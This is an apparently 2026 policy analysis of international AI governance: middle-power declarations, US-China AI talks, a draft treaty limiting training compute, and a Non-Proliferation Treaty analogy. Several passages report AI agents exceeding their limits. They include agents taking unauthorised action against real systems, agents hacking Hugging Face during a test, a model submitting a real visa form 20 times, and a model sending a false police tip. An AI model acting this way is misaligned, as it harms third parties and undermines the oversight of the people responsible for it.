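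The same article lists the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as missing. Macron's government was pressing the UN Security Council to discuss AI that same week, which made France's absence surprising enough that Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* put it in the headline. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, said he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during his country's coming presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, so he may have preferred not to sign other people's terms first.

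### The Paris Call

Seven weeks later Macron assembled about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, in person and by video. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part. The United States did not sign the Paris Call, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

The list of signatories grew quickly here too. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. By the next morning, the version on Government.nl listed nine, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Canadian version also lists ten companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The Dutch version omits one of the ten, Sakana AI of Japan. The wording also differs slightly, as only the Dutch text includes "verification" among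 the subjects that need immediate results.

Developers made the most specific promises. They agreed to disclose their models' capabilities and known risks, and to have ways to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers, and recognised that the law should make clear who is responsible when a model causes large-scale damage, including across borders. Everyone agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of evaluations in a standard format and put them in a shared public repository.

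| | Call for Control | Paris Call |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 20 at the launch, plus the European Commission | 6 on the day, 9 by the next morning |
| Companies | None | 9 or 10, depending on the list |
| Outside testing | Mandatory before release | "Where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" |
| Serious incidents | Shared reporting | Common classification and timely sharing; explore whether a new mechanism would help |
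| International body | Explore a new one | Use existing networks such as NAAIMES |
| Capability limits | States would meet when models cross unnamed thresholds | None |
| Legally binding | No | No |

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. The criticism is fair, because the declaration has no deadlines and no shared limit on risk. In one respect it is weaker than the 2024 Seoul promises, which included risk limits, though each company set its own.

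The signatories also promise strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" establish or recognise. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the home authorities are American, and the US government has been moving away from such standards. *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026) reports that executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House on 29 September. The commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards, and no public authority receives reports or can impose penalties.

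Still, three leading American companies accepted outside evaluation and incident sharing in the Paris Call, which their own government had not signed. A practitioner named Hodes expects progress to come mainly through "convergence through practice", in which voluntary promises gradually become common standards and then something customers demand. If that happens, the standard format for results may matter more than the declaration's larger promises.

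### Signing with both sides

The Paris Call and the Call for Control have not produced a bloc opposed to the United States. Only Bahrain, Canada, Finland, the Netherlands and Norway signed both. Five of the United States' nine partners in the American-led San Francisco Declaration on supply chains had also signed one of the two calls. Britain and Japan had signed the Paris Call six days earlier, and Australia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates had already signed the Call for Control. Norway and Finland, which organised the Call for Control, had joined Pax Silica by late June.

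None of these texts is binding, so a government gives up little by signing several, and doing so keeps it on good terms with more partners. Chatham House describes aligning with an AI superpower as a bet that it will stay "both willing and able to provide access". It advises countries that make the bet to get formal terms and keep a way out. Britain and Japan seem to be doing something like this, though their terms are not very formal.

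The follow-up so far has been modest. On 12 November Britain and Norway agreed that UK AISI and its Norwegian counterpart would share practice. The agreement, set out in the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), creates no legal obligations. Nordic Defence Sector's *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026) reports that Norway will make frontier AI safety its main priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027. The region's ministers also adopted a statement on their overreliance on a few digital suppliers, so in this region, at least, safety and independence from American companies are on the same agenda.

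### What middle powers have enacted

Domestic law is a better guide to a government's intentions than a declaration. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines rules on general-purpose AI in twenty jurisdictions without a frontier developer, counting the European Union as one. It checks whether each has provisions for assessing severe risks, evaluating models, prohibiting certain conduct or capabilities, and reporting serious incidents.

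Sixteen of the twenty jurisdictions had provisions in at least three of the four areas, but only 22% of the provisions were in binding law, with the rest in guidance, strategies, codes and similar documents. Eleven jurisdictions covered all four areas on paper, and only five of those had more than one provision in each. Prohibitions concerned how people use a system nearly four times as often as what a system can do, so authorities usually have to wait for misuse before they can enforce them. Almost none of the evaluation bodies had the power to act on their findings.

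No jurisdiction in the survey outside the European Union legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Most of the leaders who called for mandatory testing in September would have to pass new laws to require it. Schwab and colleagues argue that governments can fill many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement. For example, Kenya, which signed the Call for Control, and Nigeria are drafting some of the strictest duties on AI providers in the survey. The data stop at 30 July 2026, before either call, so repeating the survey in a year or two would be a fair test of whether the calls led to any change.

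### What a binding version would cover

If every country that signed the Call for Control at its launch turned it into binding law, the law would directly cover very few developers. Schwab and colleagues use the threshold in a Californian law, which treats a model as frontier if its training took more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Published estimates put Canada's Cohere and France's Mistral below that threshold, and no other company in the signatory countries is a strong candidate to exceed it. A looser measure is the list of sixteen companies that signed at Seoul. Three of them, Cohere and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates, would come under the law, and Mistral would be a fourth if the Commission's signature brought in the whole European Union.

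According to Epoch AI's October count, countries other than the United States and China together received 18% of the computing capacity added since 2022. That includes Britain, France, Japan and India, so the signatories must have less. If they have half, the law would directly cover 9%. Their share of new capacity is probably shrinking, because the United States received 78% in the first half of 2026. If China's share stayed at about 10%, all the others received 12%, and the signatories' half would be 6%. American cloud companies also own some of the data centres in these countries, and could move a training run to the United States to avoid the law.

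Conditions on sales could reach much further. A rule that no company may sell an untested model in the signatory countries would affect almost all the big American developers, because they sell in nearly all of those countries. If the rule governed everything they did with the computing power in the United States, it would add 72 percentage points to the 9%.

| Measure | Covered directly | Upper limit with conditions on sales |
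|---|---|---|
| Developers above the Californian threshold | Probably none | Every one that sells in these markets |
| Companies that signed at Seoul | 3 of 16 | All 16 |
| Computing power added since 2022 | About 9%, and less than 18% | About 81%, or 91% if Chinese developers complied too |

The real effect would be far below the upper limit. The signatories produce roughly 15% of the world's economic output, or about a quarter with the rest of the European Union. A developer might earn 20% of its revenue there and sell each model for six months before replacing it. If it had to complete a month of outside testing before selling a model there, delaying the launch everywhere would cost it a sixth of the model's sales, or about 17%, while leaving these markets would cost 20%. Delaying the launch only in these markets would cost a sixth of 20%, or about 3%, so the developer would probably do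 that.

The signatories' customers would then be safer from a flawed model, but people elsewhere would already be using it, including anyone who wanted help with a cyberattack on the signatories. A rule on sales also would not apply to a model that a company used only internally, and would be hard to enforce for open-weight models.

### Market access as leverage

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, wants governments to use market access as leverage anyway. In *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (2026), he proposes that every country require licences to develop and to release AI, make companies liable for harm and executives criminally liable for serious harm, and halt work on the most dangerous capabilities, in particular AI that improves itself. Companies that could not meet basic safety requirements would lose access to the market.

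For a coalition's market-access rule to make frontier development safer, developers must value access to the market more than the cost of complying, and governments must be able to tell who is complying. Developers must also comply by changing the model itself in every country, rather than only the version they offer in the coalition's market. The coalition's governments must keep the rule when Washington objects.

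Researchers disagree about whether complying with European rules would change the AI model itself. Christoph, whose argument Schwab and colleagues summarise, contrasts AI with data protection. European privacy law led companies to rebuild their data systems, after which they had no reason to keep a weaker system elsewhere. Christoph argues that an AI company, by contrast, can sell the same model everywhere and write extra documents for Europe at little cost. Iradukunda, writing in 2025, argues that the safety measures in the European code of practice apply to the model itself and that making a separate model for each market would cost too much, so the code becomes a worldwide minimum for companies that sign it.

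Both could be right about different rules. A duty to publish a risk assessment would probably change only the paperwork, but a duty to fix a flaw that lets users get help with a bioweapon would probably lead the developer to repair the model for everybody, because it gains little from keeping the flawed version. Middle powers that want influence abroad should therefore set conditions on what a model can do. Schwab and colleagues found this kind of rule least often.

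Keeping such a rule under American pressure may be harder. The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives' *Will Canada govern AI for the public good* describes 260 complaints that ten American technology lobby groups sent to US trade negotiators about rules in more than 40 countries. Most concerned data flows, digital taxes and cloud services, so companies already have a well-used way to turn their objections into trade disputes. The United States would find it harder to punish twenty countries with the same rule than one, provided they stayed united, which the supporters of the shipping charge did not do in 2025.

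### Testing, computing power and chokepoints

Pooled testing is the least ambitious proposal and the closest to being put into practice. Its supporters assume that a country without its own testers can rely on another country's results, that the testers will get access to models, and that somebody will act on what they find. The Paris Call's common format would help countries rely on each other's results. Access is less certain, as Britain learned in September when the White House asked companies to hold back new models. A hospital or bank regulator could act on a bad result even if the testing body has no powers of its own. Schwab and colleagues think middle powers can contribute most through practical arrangements like these, because they cannot write treaties that bind the leading companies.

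A joint frontier model would be far more expensive. In an interview with Tom Reed, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment estimates that a group of allied democracies would need about $500 billion over four years to build one. He argues that they should pool their money to do so because frontier AI will become a basic input to the economy, and the countries that own it will pull further and further ahead. In his view, the others will be customers, with little to bargain with if an owner wants their land or a military base.

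Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* reports that five American companies expect to invest more than $700 billion in capital projects in 2026, much of it for AI. Leicht's plan comes to $125 billion a year, or about 18% of that. This might be enough to build a model somewhat behind the leading ones. Brookings thinks no coalition can match American spending, and recommends concentrating on important regulated uses where control and reliability matter more than price. Neither plan is mainly about safety. If a joint model succeeded, there would at least be one new frontier developer instead of several national ones, so a later limit on training would need fewer parties to agree.

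Replying to Leicht in *The Future's Not Set*, the blogger guywj suggests a cheaper first step, in which middle powers would combine their supply-chain chokepoints, such as lithography machines and memory chips, to bargain for access to frontier AI. This would work only if the countries acted together, Washington believed they would carry out a threat, and they could survive the response. None of that looks likely at present. Japan and South Korea, which hold several of these chokepoints, signed the San Francisco Declaration, and South Korea relies on American troops. Les Rencontres Économiques' *Power in the Twenty-First Century* warns that Washington gains leverage by dealing with middle powers one at a time, and that a coalition in which every member has a veto moves only as fast as its least ambitious member.

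The blogger also wants access rather than restraint. Countries could in principle use the same leverage to demand inspections or incident reports, but a government that risked a trade war would probably want something its voters could use.

### A treaty that others could join later

Supporters of a treaty without the two leading AI powers see it as part of a longer process, since it would probably do little to limit frontier training straight away. *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, starts from the observation that AI misuse and loss of control can harm people across borders, so a government may be unable to protect its citizens alone. Countries could agree on general duties first and leave detailed limits to later protocols, as they did for climate change. Carney has proposed a related "technology stability" body that would help set norms.

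The members of a middle-power version would open the treaty to the United States and China from the start and expect them to join later. In the meantime, members would test the reporting rules and verification methods on each other. If a serious accident or a change of government then made Washington or Beijing want an agreement, a working one would already exist, saving years of negotiation in a fast-moving field. This approach fits Chatham House's view that real coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis, and only where there are institutions to build on.

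The plan's last step is weak because great powers rarely like rules that others wrote. China might object less than the United States to working through the UN, since it is not opposed to international oversight there, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). But if Canada and Kenya tested verification methods on each other, the results would provide little evidence of whether those methods would work on Chinese or American data centres with hundreds of thousands of chips.

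Early drafting can also put off smaller countries. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation, opened a convention on AI to the whole world in 2024. Of the eleven non-member countries that had helped negotiate it, five were Latin American, six were rich economies, and none was African. Cameroon and Ghana became observers on the Council's AI committee only after the text was final. The Call for Control did better, with Kenya and South Africa on the list from the first day.

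### The case against regulating from outside

Leicht, the best-known critic of these efforts, urges safety advocates in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong* to turn from global governance to the national interests of middle powers, many of which are rediscovering national ambition. Schwab and colleagues set out his wider argument, which holds that the EU AI Act was the great hope for regulating AI from outside the United States but has faltered. It has been delayed repeatedly, and its enforcement against frontier developers is politically fragile. On this view, international agreements cannot bind a United States that regards control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules with effects abroad used to work because few politicians paid attention to them, but that is no longer true. The argument concludes that middle powers get the disruption AI causes and few of the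 gains, and should work on how they use AI instead. Leicht and Ball (2026) argue in *The Race Worth Winning* that the race middle powers can win is the one to adopt frontier AI well in government and business.

Much of his argument is persuasive. The coverage figures support him on limits to training, since the signatories' direct share is tiny and a developer can often comply with the limits without changing what it does elsewhere. American tariff threats over European digital rules are good evidence that the years of little conflict have ended. But he is probably too quick to dismiss the AI Act, because the delay proposed in 2025 did not change the largest developers' duties.

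His alternative also leaves a gap, because careful use of AI in Danish hospitals does not protect against a pathogen that someone in a third country designs with an American model. Shared testing and incident reports could help with that, and they don't require anyone to bind the US government. The two approaches can support each other, because developers would not want to lose a country that buys a lot of AI, though that country would also suffer more if they left.

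Another criticism is that middle powers have too little in common. Oxford Political Review's *Beyond the Carney Moment* (2026) argues that they find it easier to agree on economic gains in particular sectors than on principles. It cites the varied partners in Canada's AI strategy, which include Saudi Arabia, India, Japan and several European states. The signatories of the Call for Control are just as varied. Fear of an uncontrolled AI system may be a better basis for cooperation than shared political values, since autocracies feel it too, but governments that share this fear may still disagree badly about who should inspect whom.

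### Strain or the incidents of 2026

Strain was probably not the main cause of the coalition, which would otherwise have formed earlier. In January Trump threatened eight European countries over Greenland, the war against Iran then divided NATO, and in June Washington cut foreigners off from two Anthropic models. Governments threatened trade retaliation, raised defence budgets and planned AI of their own, but they did not jointly call for control of frontier models. In August, the Oxford Political Review article was still criticising Canada and others for missing the chance of a wider middle-power response.

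The news about AI then became much more alarming. In July UK AISI and two developers had described AI agents taking unauthorised action against real systems and people during tests. UK AISI's account alone included 19 such events. That summer, AI agents in an OpenAI test run hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In September Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10%. Over 1,000 AI workers in the United States signed an appeal to slow down, and the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI also gave warnings.

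Støre gives the warnings as his reason. In Digi.no's *KI-advarsler har fått Støre til å ringe utlandet* (2026), published five days before the launch, he said that governments would have stepped in if three heads of arms companies had admitted to losing control of their products. He said he was contacting foreign colleagues to work out a political response. The Finnish president's press release, *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (2026), also gives the executives' warnings as background. Leaders have diplomatic reasons not to blame Washington in public, but the timing is consistent with the reason they gave.

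Strain with the United States may have influenced which countries signed the Call for Control. Six of the eight countries that Trump threatened over Greenland are in the European Union: Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden. Four of those six signed the call at its launch, compared with four of the other 21 members. Geography could explain much of this large difference, because two Nordic governments organised the call and would naturally have asked their neighbours first. Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the Gulf states also signed, though they had no comparable quarrel with Washington.

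Støre also told the Wall Street Journal that all he heard from the American president was that beating China mattered. That is a complaint about American AI policy, which would have been the same if Trump had never mentioned Greenland. Leaders acted in September because of the incidents, and they acted without the United States because it opposed AI rules. Two years of quarrels had probably made them more willing to act without it, and had given leaders like Carney practice at working around Washington. They would probably still have issued a call of this kind under a friendlier administration with the same view of AI, though perhaps with fewer signatories.

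## A bargain between the United States and China

The United States and China signed neither of the autumn's calls, but an agreement between them could limit most frontier training. If that is the only agreement that counts, American quarrels with allies matter little. People who take this view believe that the two countries have nearly all the leading developers, that others will follow or can be made to, and that a deal with fewer parties is easier to reach. Chinese officials sometimes speak in similar terms. In May 2026, a foreign ministry spokesperson said the "two leading AI powers" needed to work together on governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

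### The talks of 2026

American and Chinese officials discussed AI in Geneva in May 2024, but no second meeting followed. That November Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump and Xi agreed to a new dialogue in Beijing in May 2026.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng held the first session of their dialogue on AI in New York in September, as part of their trade talks, according to CCTV News' *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported that Bessent wanted protocols for risks such as runaway AI agents and attacks by non-state groups. Bessent also blamed OpenAI's management for its agents' attack on Hugging Face, and said AI companies could slow down whenever they liked. Because the same officials negotiate over tariffs, a breakdown in trade talks could also stop the discussion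 of AI. The current trade truce runs out on 10 January 2027, according to Ng (2026), *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. The two governments announced a continuing AI dialogue and a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. They also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could keep disputes from escalating.

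ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ in a few places:

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| What the channel is for | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |

The White House said the leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", but the Chinese statement kept "AI". Trump uses "super intelligence" for all AI, while researchers use it for systems far more capable than people. Officials who had to decide quickly whether to send a warning would need to know which meaning applied.

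The leaders also differed in emphasis. Xi said AI must develop under human control, according to ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), while Trump was reluctant to add guardrails that might cause the United States to lose its lead.

On 10 November Bessent said in a speech that he also expected the two countries to exchange good practice on testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as wanting to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". A week later, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found that there was still no public statement of who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert.

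Trump and Xi met again for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, shortly after Washington tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for the whole relationship. It does not mention military AI, but AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent saying the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. Such an agreement would go further than the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons.

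*US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), from the news aggregator BigGo Finance, reports a wider agreement. The Chinese account does not mention one, so it is doubtful that the two sides settled anything specific.

It is also unclear whether the promised November round took place. Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month on 24 November, and there is no public sign of a separate session by early December. Officials may have counted the talks in Shenzhen as that round. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

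These results are modest, but they support part of the case for a two-power deal. Quarrels with allies did not prevent the United States from agreeing to an incident channel with China, its main rival, in the same week that it stayed out of the Call for Control, which includes a similar request. But a warning channel like this requires very little of either side, and neither has offered to limit what its companies may train.

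### A draft treaty led by two powers

A much more ambitious plan comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group that expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with current methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) contains a draft treaty that could halt the most dangerous AI development for decades.

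The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement. A technical body would coordinate the checks. The main limits depend on how many arithmetic operations a developer uses to train a model:

- Nobody could train a new model with more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations.
- Training with between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> operations would need approval and monitoring, and could use only listed techniques.
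- Smaller training runs would need no permission.
- Further training of an existing model could not exceed 10<sup>23</sup> operations.
- Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s would have to be in a monitored facility.

The limit on chips supports the limits on training. A secret project with sixteen H100s running at half their peak speed would take about four years to perform 10<sup>24</sup> operations. But Scher and colleagues cite evidence that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued for four years, the same chips could produce a model of equal ability in about 18 days. This is why the draft also bans research that would advance AI towards superintelligence.

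Intelligence agencies and police forces in the member countries would search for existing chips, using sales records, power consumption and informants. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips they monitored. Other inspectors would interview researchers, perhaps tens of thousands. The United States and China could also gather their own evidence rather than rely on a common inspectorate. Finding hidden chips would be difficult because smugglers have already brought many into China, and a hidden group of only 17 H100s would break the rules.

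Other states would ban the same activities at home, admit inspectors, and support action against countries outside the treaty, or at least not obstruct it. A state with "significant power or specific leverage over AI development" might get a seat on the Council. Countries that refused to join would not be allowed to have large numbers of AI chips or the factories to make them. Members could impose sanctions and, if those failed, disrupt a dangerous project by other means.

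Scher and colleagues expect nearly all countries to join the treaty once Washington and Beijing lead, partly for security and access to permitted AI infrastructure. They admit the political will does not exist yet, and propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures. They also admit the United States would give up its lead in AI under the treaty, which Trump said he wanted to protect.

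### What the two powers would still need

The claim about developers is broadly right, but a treaty also has to stop developers who would otherwise catch up. Scher and colleagues estimate that without worldwide enforcement, the closest developer elsewhere would do so in perhaps a couple of years.

A strict limit also involves more governments. The draft's ceiling of 10<sup>24</sup> operations is one hundredth of California's threshold for a frontier model. Even fairly modest models exceed it, like China's DeepSeek-R1, which took roughly four times as much computing. A limit this low could therefore restrict companies such as Mistral and Cohere, which few people would call frontier developers. A looser limit would affect fewer countries but allow more dangerous models.

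Allies would also have to help carry out the treaty, since their factories and records are essential for counting chips. Inspectors could enter buildings in the Netherlands, Japan or Britain only if that country's law allowed it. Threatening to cut off chips would work against a country that imports them, but much less well against countries that make chips or the machines used to produce them. Washington could put pressure on those countries in other ways, but that would add to the quarrels it already has.

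Bargaining is simpler with only two parties in one respect, because neither has to satisfy a dozen others before changing a rule. But the hardest problem, each side's suspicion of the other, would remain. A two-member council could also deadlock when one member accused the other of cheating. A third country with good intelligence services and no frontier developer of its own might then be useful as a witness.

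Many allies might welcome such a treaty anyway, including those that signed the Call for Control. They would probably object more to their own place in a two-power deal than to its purpose.

### How the Non-Proliferation Treaty won over West Germany

The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which Scher and colleagues used as a model for their preamble, shows what it can take to win allies over. In the 1960s, the United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Their delegates jointly chaired the negotiations in Geneva and wrote most of the treaty.

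The Soviet Union was most concerned about West Germany. The United States had proposed a NATO fleet with nuclear missiles and crews from several countries, in which West Germany would have had a share. The Soviet Union would not accept a treaty that allowed this. The United States gave up the fleet, and in December 1966 NATO created a group in which West Germany could take part in nuclear planning without controlling any weapons. In August 1967 the two superpowers presented identical drafts of the treaty. They left the article on inspections blank because they had not agreed on it.

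West German politicians were furious about the treaty. Chancellor Kurt Georg Kiesinger spoke of "atomic complicity" between the superpowers, and Finance Minister Franz Josef Strauss compared it to the Treaty of Versailles. They worried that inspectors would learn their industry's secrets, and that their country would permanently give up the option of building nuclear weapons without being sure of American protection. Italy and Japan shared some of these worries.

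The allies could not replace the superpowers' design, but they did get changes and assurances:

| Allied concern | What the allies obtained |
|---|---|
| American protection | American nuclear weapons could stay on allied territory under American control, and NATO's planning group continued |
| Inspectors and industrial secrets | Members of the European nuclear agency Euratom could negotiate inspections together and keep a role for their own inspectors |
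| A disadvantage for civilian industry | The United States and Britain offered to open their own civilian nuclear plants to inspection |
| A permanent commitment | The treaty would run for 25 years, after which its members would decide whether to extend it |

Even so, West Germany signed the treaty only in November 1969, after Willy Brandt became chancellor. When it signed, it declared that it expected NATO to keep protecting it. It ratified the treaty in May 1975, and Japan did so a year later. The treaty had taken effect in 1970 without either of them, but it could not achieve Moscow's main aim, keeping West Germany from acquiring nuclear weapons, until West Germany was bound by it.

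In 1971, the United States withdrew a division of about 20,000 troops from South Korea. The withdrawal made American protection look less certain, which encouraged President Park Chung-hee to begin a secret nuclear weapons programme. Washington discovered it and threatened to reconsider the whole relationship, including military support. South Korea ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 and later gave up the programme. Washington had the means to stop Park because he depended on the alliance.

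The treaty did not depend on good relations between the United States and its allies. France had left NATO's military command in 1966, and American senators were demanding large troop cuts in Europe while the talks went on. But the United States could still offer a guarantee that its allies wanted and mostly believed. By 2026 most Europeans polled doubted it. Washington could also offer access to AI models, but allies have seen it interrupt that access. Either promise would probably win less from allies today than the guarantee did in 1968, so Washington might have to add firmer terms or a seat on the Council.

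The comparison is imperfect. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons, whereas the proposal by Scher and colleagues would restrict the United States and China along with everyone else, which might seem fairer. But West Germany mainly had to refrain from building nuclear weapons, while the Netherlands or South Korea would have to help run the system for counting chips. Delay would also be more harmful, because AI could change radically in the almost seven years West Germany took to ratify the treaty after it opened for signature.

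The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has grown to 191 members, which supports the claim that most countries will follow the leading powers. But India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built nuclear weapons, and North Korea built them after leaving. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these failures and argue that an AI treaty could not allow even one.

### Whether Beijing could trust Washington

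Beijing has seen Washington threaten Denmark and leave dozens of international bodies. Schmidt found that leaving a treaty mainly damages relations with its other members, which suggests that the quarrels with allies would have only a small effect on China. But Trump has also decided to leave agreements that China had joined. China helped negotiate the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, which Trump left in 2018 although inspectors had reported that Iran was complying. It also belongs to the climate convention that he ordered the United States to leave in January.

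Export controls probably matter more to Beijing than either. On 12 November, the China Daily editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) accused Washington of promoting AI cooperation while restricting technology sales to China. The new chip limits came within days. Washington sees the controls as a way to keep its advantage while there is no treaty, but in Beijing's view, a limit on training agreed now could leave China permanently behind.

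A limit on AI training would need to last long after Trump leaves office, so his friendliness towards Xi is not enough to secure one. According to Ng, Trump told Xi in Shenzhen that their countries would stay out of trouble while the two of them were in power. Trump's term ends in January 2029, so a promise that depended on both leaders would last about two years. His party has also just lost Congress, which could make it harder to pass the laws a treaty would need. CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) lists the changing politics in Washington among the threats to the détente.

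Washington also has reasons to doubt Beijing. In 2015 Xi and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking. Security firms saw such attacks fall for a time, but by 2018 a senior American official was accusing China of breaking the agreement. The deal did not provide for inspections, so the two sides could argue about compliance indefinitely. Both governments would therefore insist on strong verification of an AI treaty, however well Washington treated allies such as Denmark. For China, that would include inspectors in American data centres.

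### What a divided West does to the bargaining

Strain could weaken the American position by giving China other partners. In January 2026 Canada agreed to admit up to 49,000 Chinese electric cars a year at a low tariff, and China agreed to cut duties on Canadian canola. The deal did not involve AI, but it shows that a government in dispute with Washington may make its own deal with Beijing. If the Netherlands or Japan made a similar deal on chipmaking equipment, China would have less reason to accept limits in return for relief from export controls.

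The events of 2026 fit poorly with the argument that a divided West would make China easier to deal with. The China Daily editorial objects to confrontation between blocs, and Chinese leaders may fear that an AI agreement would lock in the advantage of an American-led coalition, so a looser alliance might seem less threatening. But Pax Silica, a supply-chain partnership, expanded while Beijing's rivals were arguing over Greenland and Iran.

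A weaker alliance could also create new dangers for China. Moscow wanted the Non-Proliferation Treaty partly because Washington could keep West Germany from getting a bomb. Similarly, an American promise on AI would be more valuable to Beijing if Japan, South Korea and Britain joined it. An estranged ally might build its own models or refuse inspectors. A president who could speak only for the United States would have less to offer China, even if he no longer had to consult allies.

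Allies that Washington bypasses do not always obstruct a deal. In July 1971 Richard Nixon announced that he would visit China, having told the Japanese government only minutes earlier. Japan was shocked, but it could not stop the visit and did not try. Instead it opened its own talks with Beijing and established diplomatic relations in September 1972, more than six years before the United States did. Nixon did not need Japan's help for his opening to China, but an AI treaty would need the cooperation of Japanese suppliers.

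The Shenzhen summit was another reminder that allies may be left out. On the day Trump met Xi, they and Vladimir Putin issued a joint declaration on global security. EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026) found no new agreement on advanced technology in the declaration. But European governments already uneasy about American troop levels could reasonably wonder what the three leaders might agree on next.

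### What China gains when the United States stays away

The American retreat from international AI governance has made it easier for China to present itself as the more cooperative power. In March 2024 the United States led the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI, and China was among more than 120 co-sponsors. In February 2026 the Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint a scientific panel on AI. Only the United States and Paraguay voted against, while China and many American allies voted in favour.

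China has also been building its own network. In July 2025 it proposed a world AI cooperation organisation based in Shanghai. Asia Times (2026) reports that a year later, at a conference there, China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly developing ones. Countries that want computing power, training and affordable models may find these partnerships more useful than a declaration about superintelligence.

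Asia Times also reports that Chinese commentators claim Washington sought talks because it feared losing the global AI race after those partnerships. But Trump and Xi had agreed to the dialogue in May, two months before the conference. The partnerships therefore cannot explain the original decision, though they may have made Washington more eager.

China has gained less influence than the large vote for a scientific panel and its 28 partnerships might suggest. The vote mainly shows American isolation, because most of those countries would have supported the panel regardless of who else did. The partnerships show interest in Chinese technology, not agreement with Chinese views on safety. China also declined to sign either the Call for Control or the Paris Call, although joining one would have been an easy way to embarrass Washington. It apparently values its freedom to decide what its own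 developers must accept more than the appearance of cooperation.

Even with limited gains in support at the UN, China could press for a treaty there rather than in private talks with Washington. Many developing countries would prefer the UN because they have a vote there, and moving the talks would also let American allies join the negotiations. But the Trump administration has accepted a direct channel with Beijing while rejecting global governance of AI, so the United States might not take part in UN talks.

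## The channels that remain open

Trump could end the incident channel with Beijing whenever he liked. He could just as easily end the links with allies that the White House runs itself, but those that run through companies, American states, Congress or scientists would be much harder to close. The newest channel run by the White House is a system for American developers to report incidents to their own government. Most of what Washington tells Beijing or anyone else about incidents would have to come from those reports.

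### Incident reports to the US government

In October 2026 Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had applied for visas. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to fill in a practice copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real form online and submitted it 20 times. The department processed none of the applications. Another Anthropic model had sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip in July, and the company noticed only in late September.

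On 9 October the leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, Trump's new AI task force, announced that developers must report incidents immediately and repair any harm. "This notification and remediation process is not optional," they wrote. *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026) notes that the statement did not explain how the government would enforce this or punish a company that did not report. The statement cited no law and referred instead to the accord that the companies had signed voluntarily at the White House ten days earlier, so the requirement rests mainly on the companies' wish to stay on good terms with the administration.

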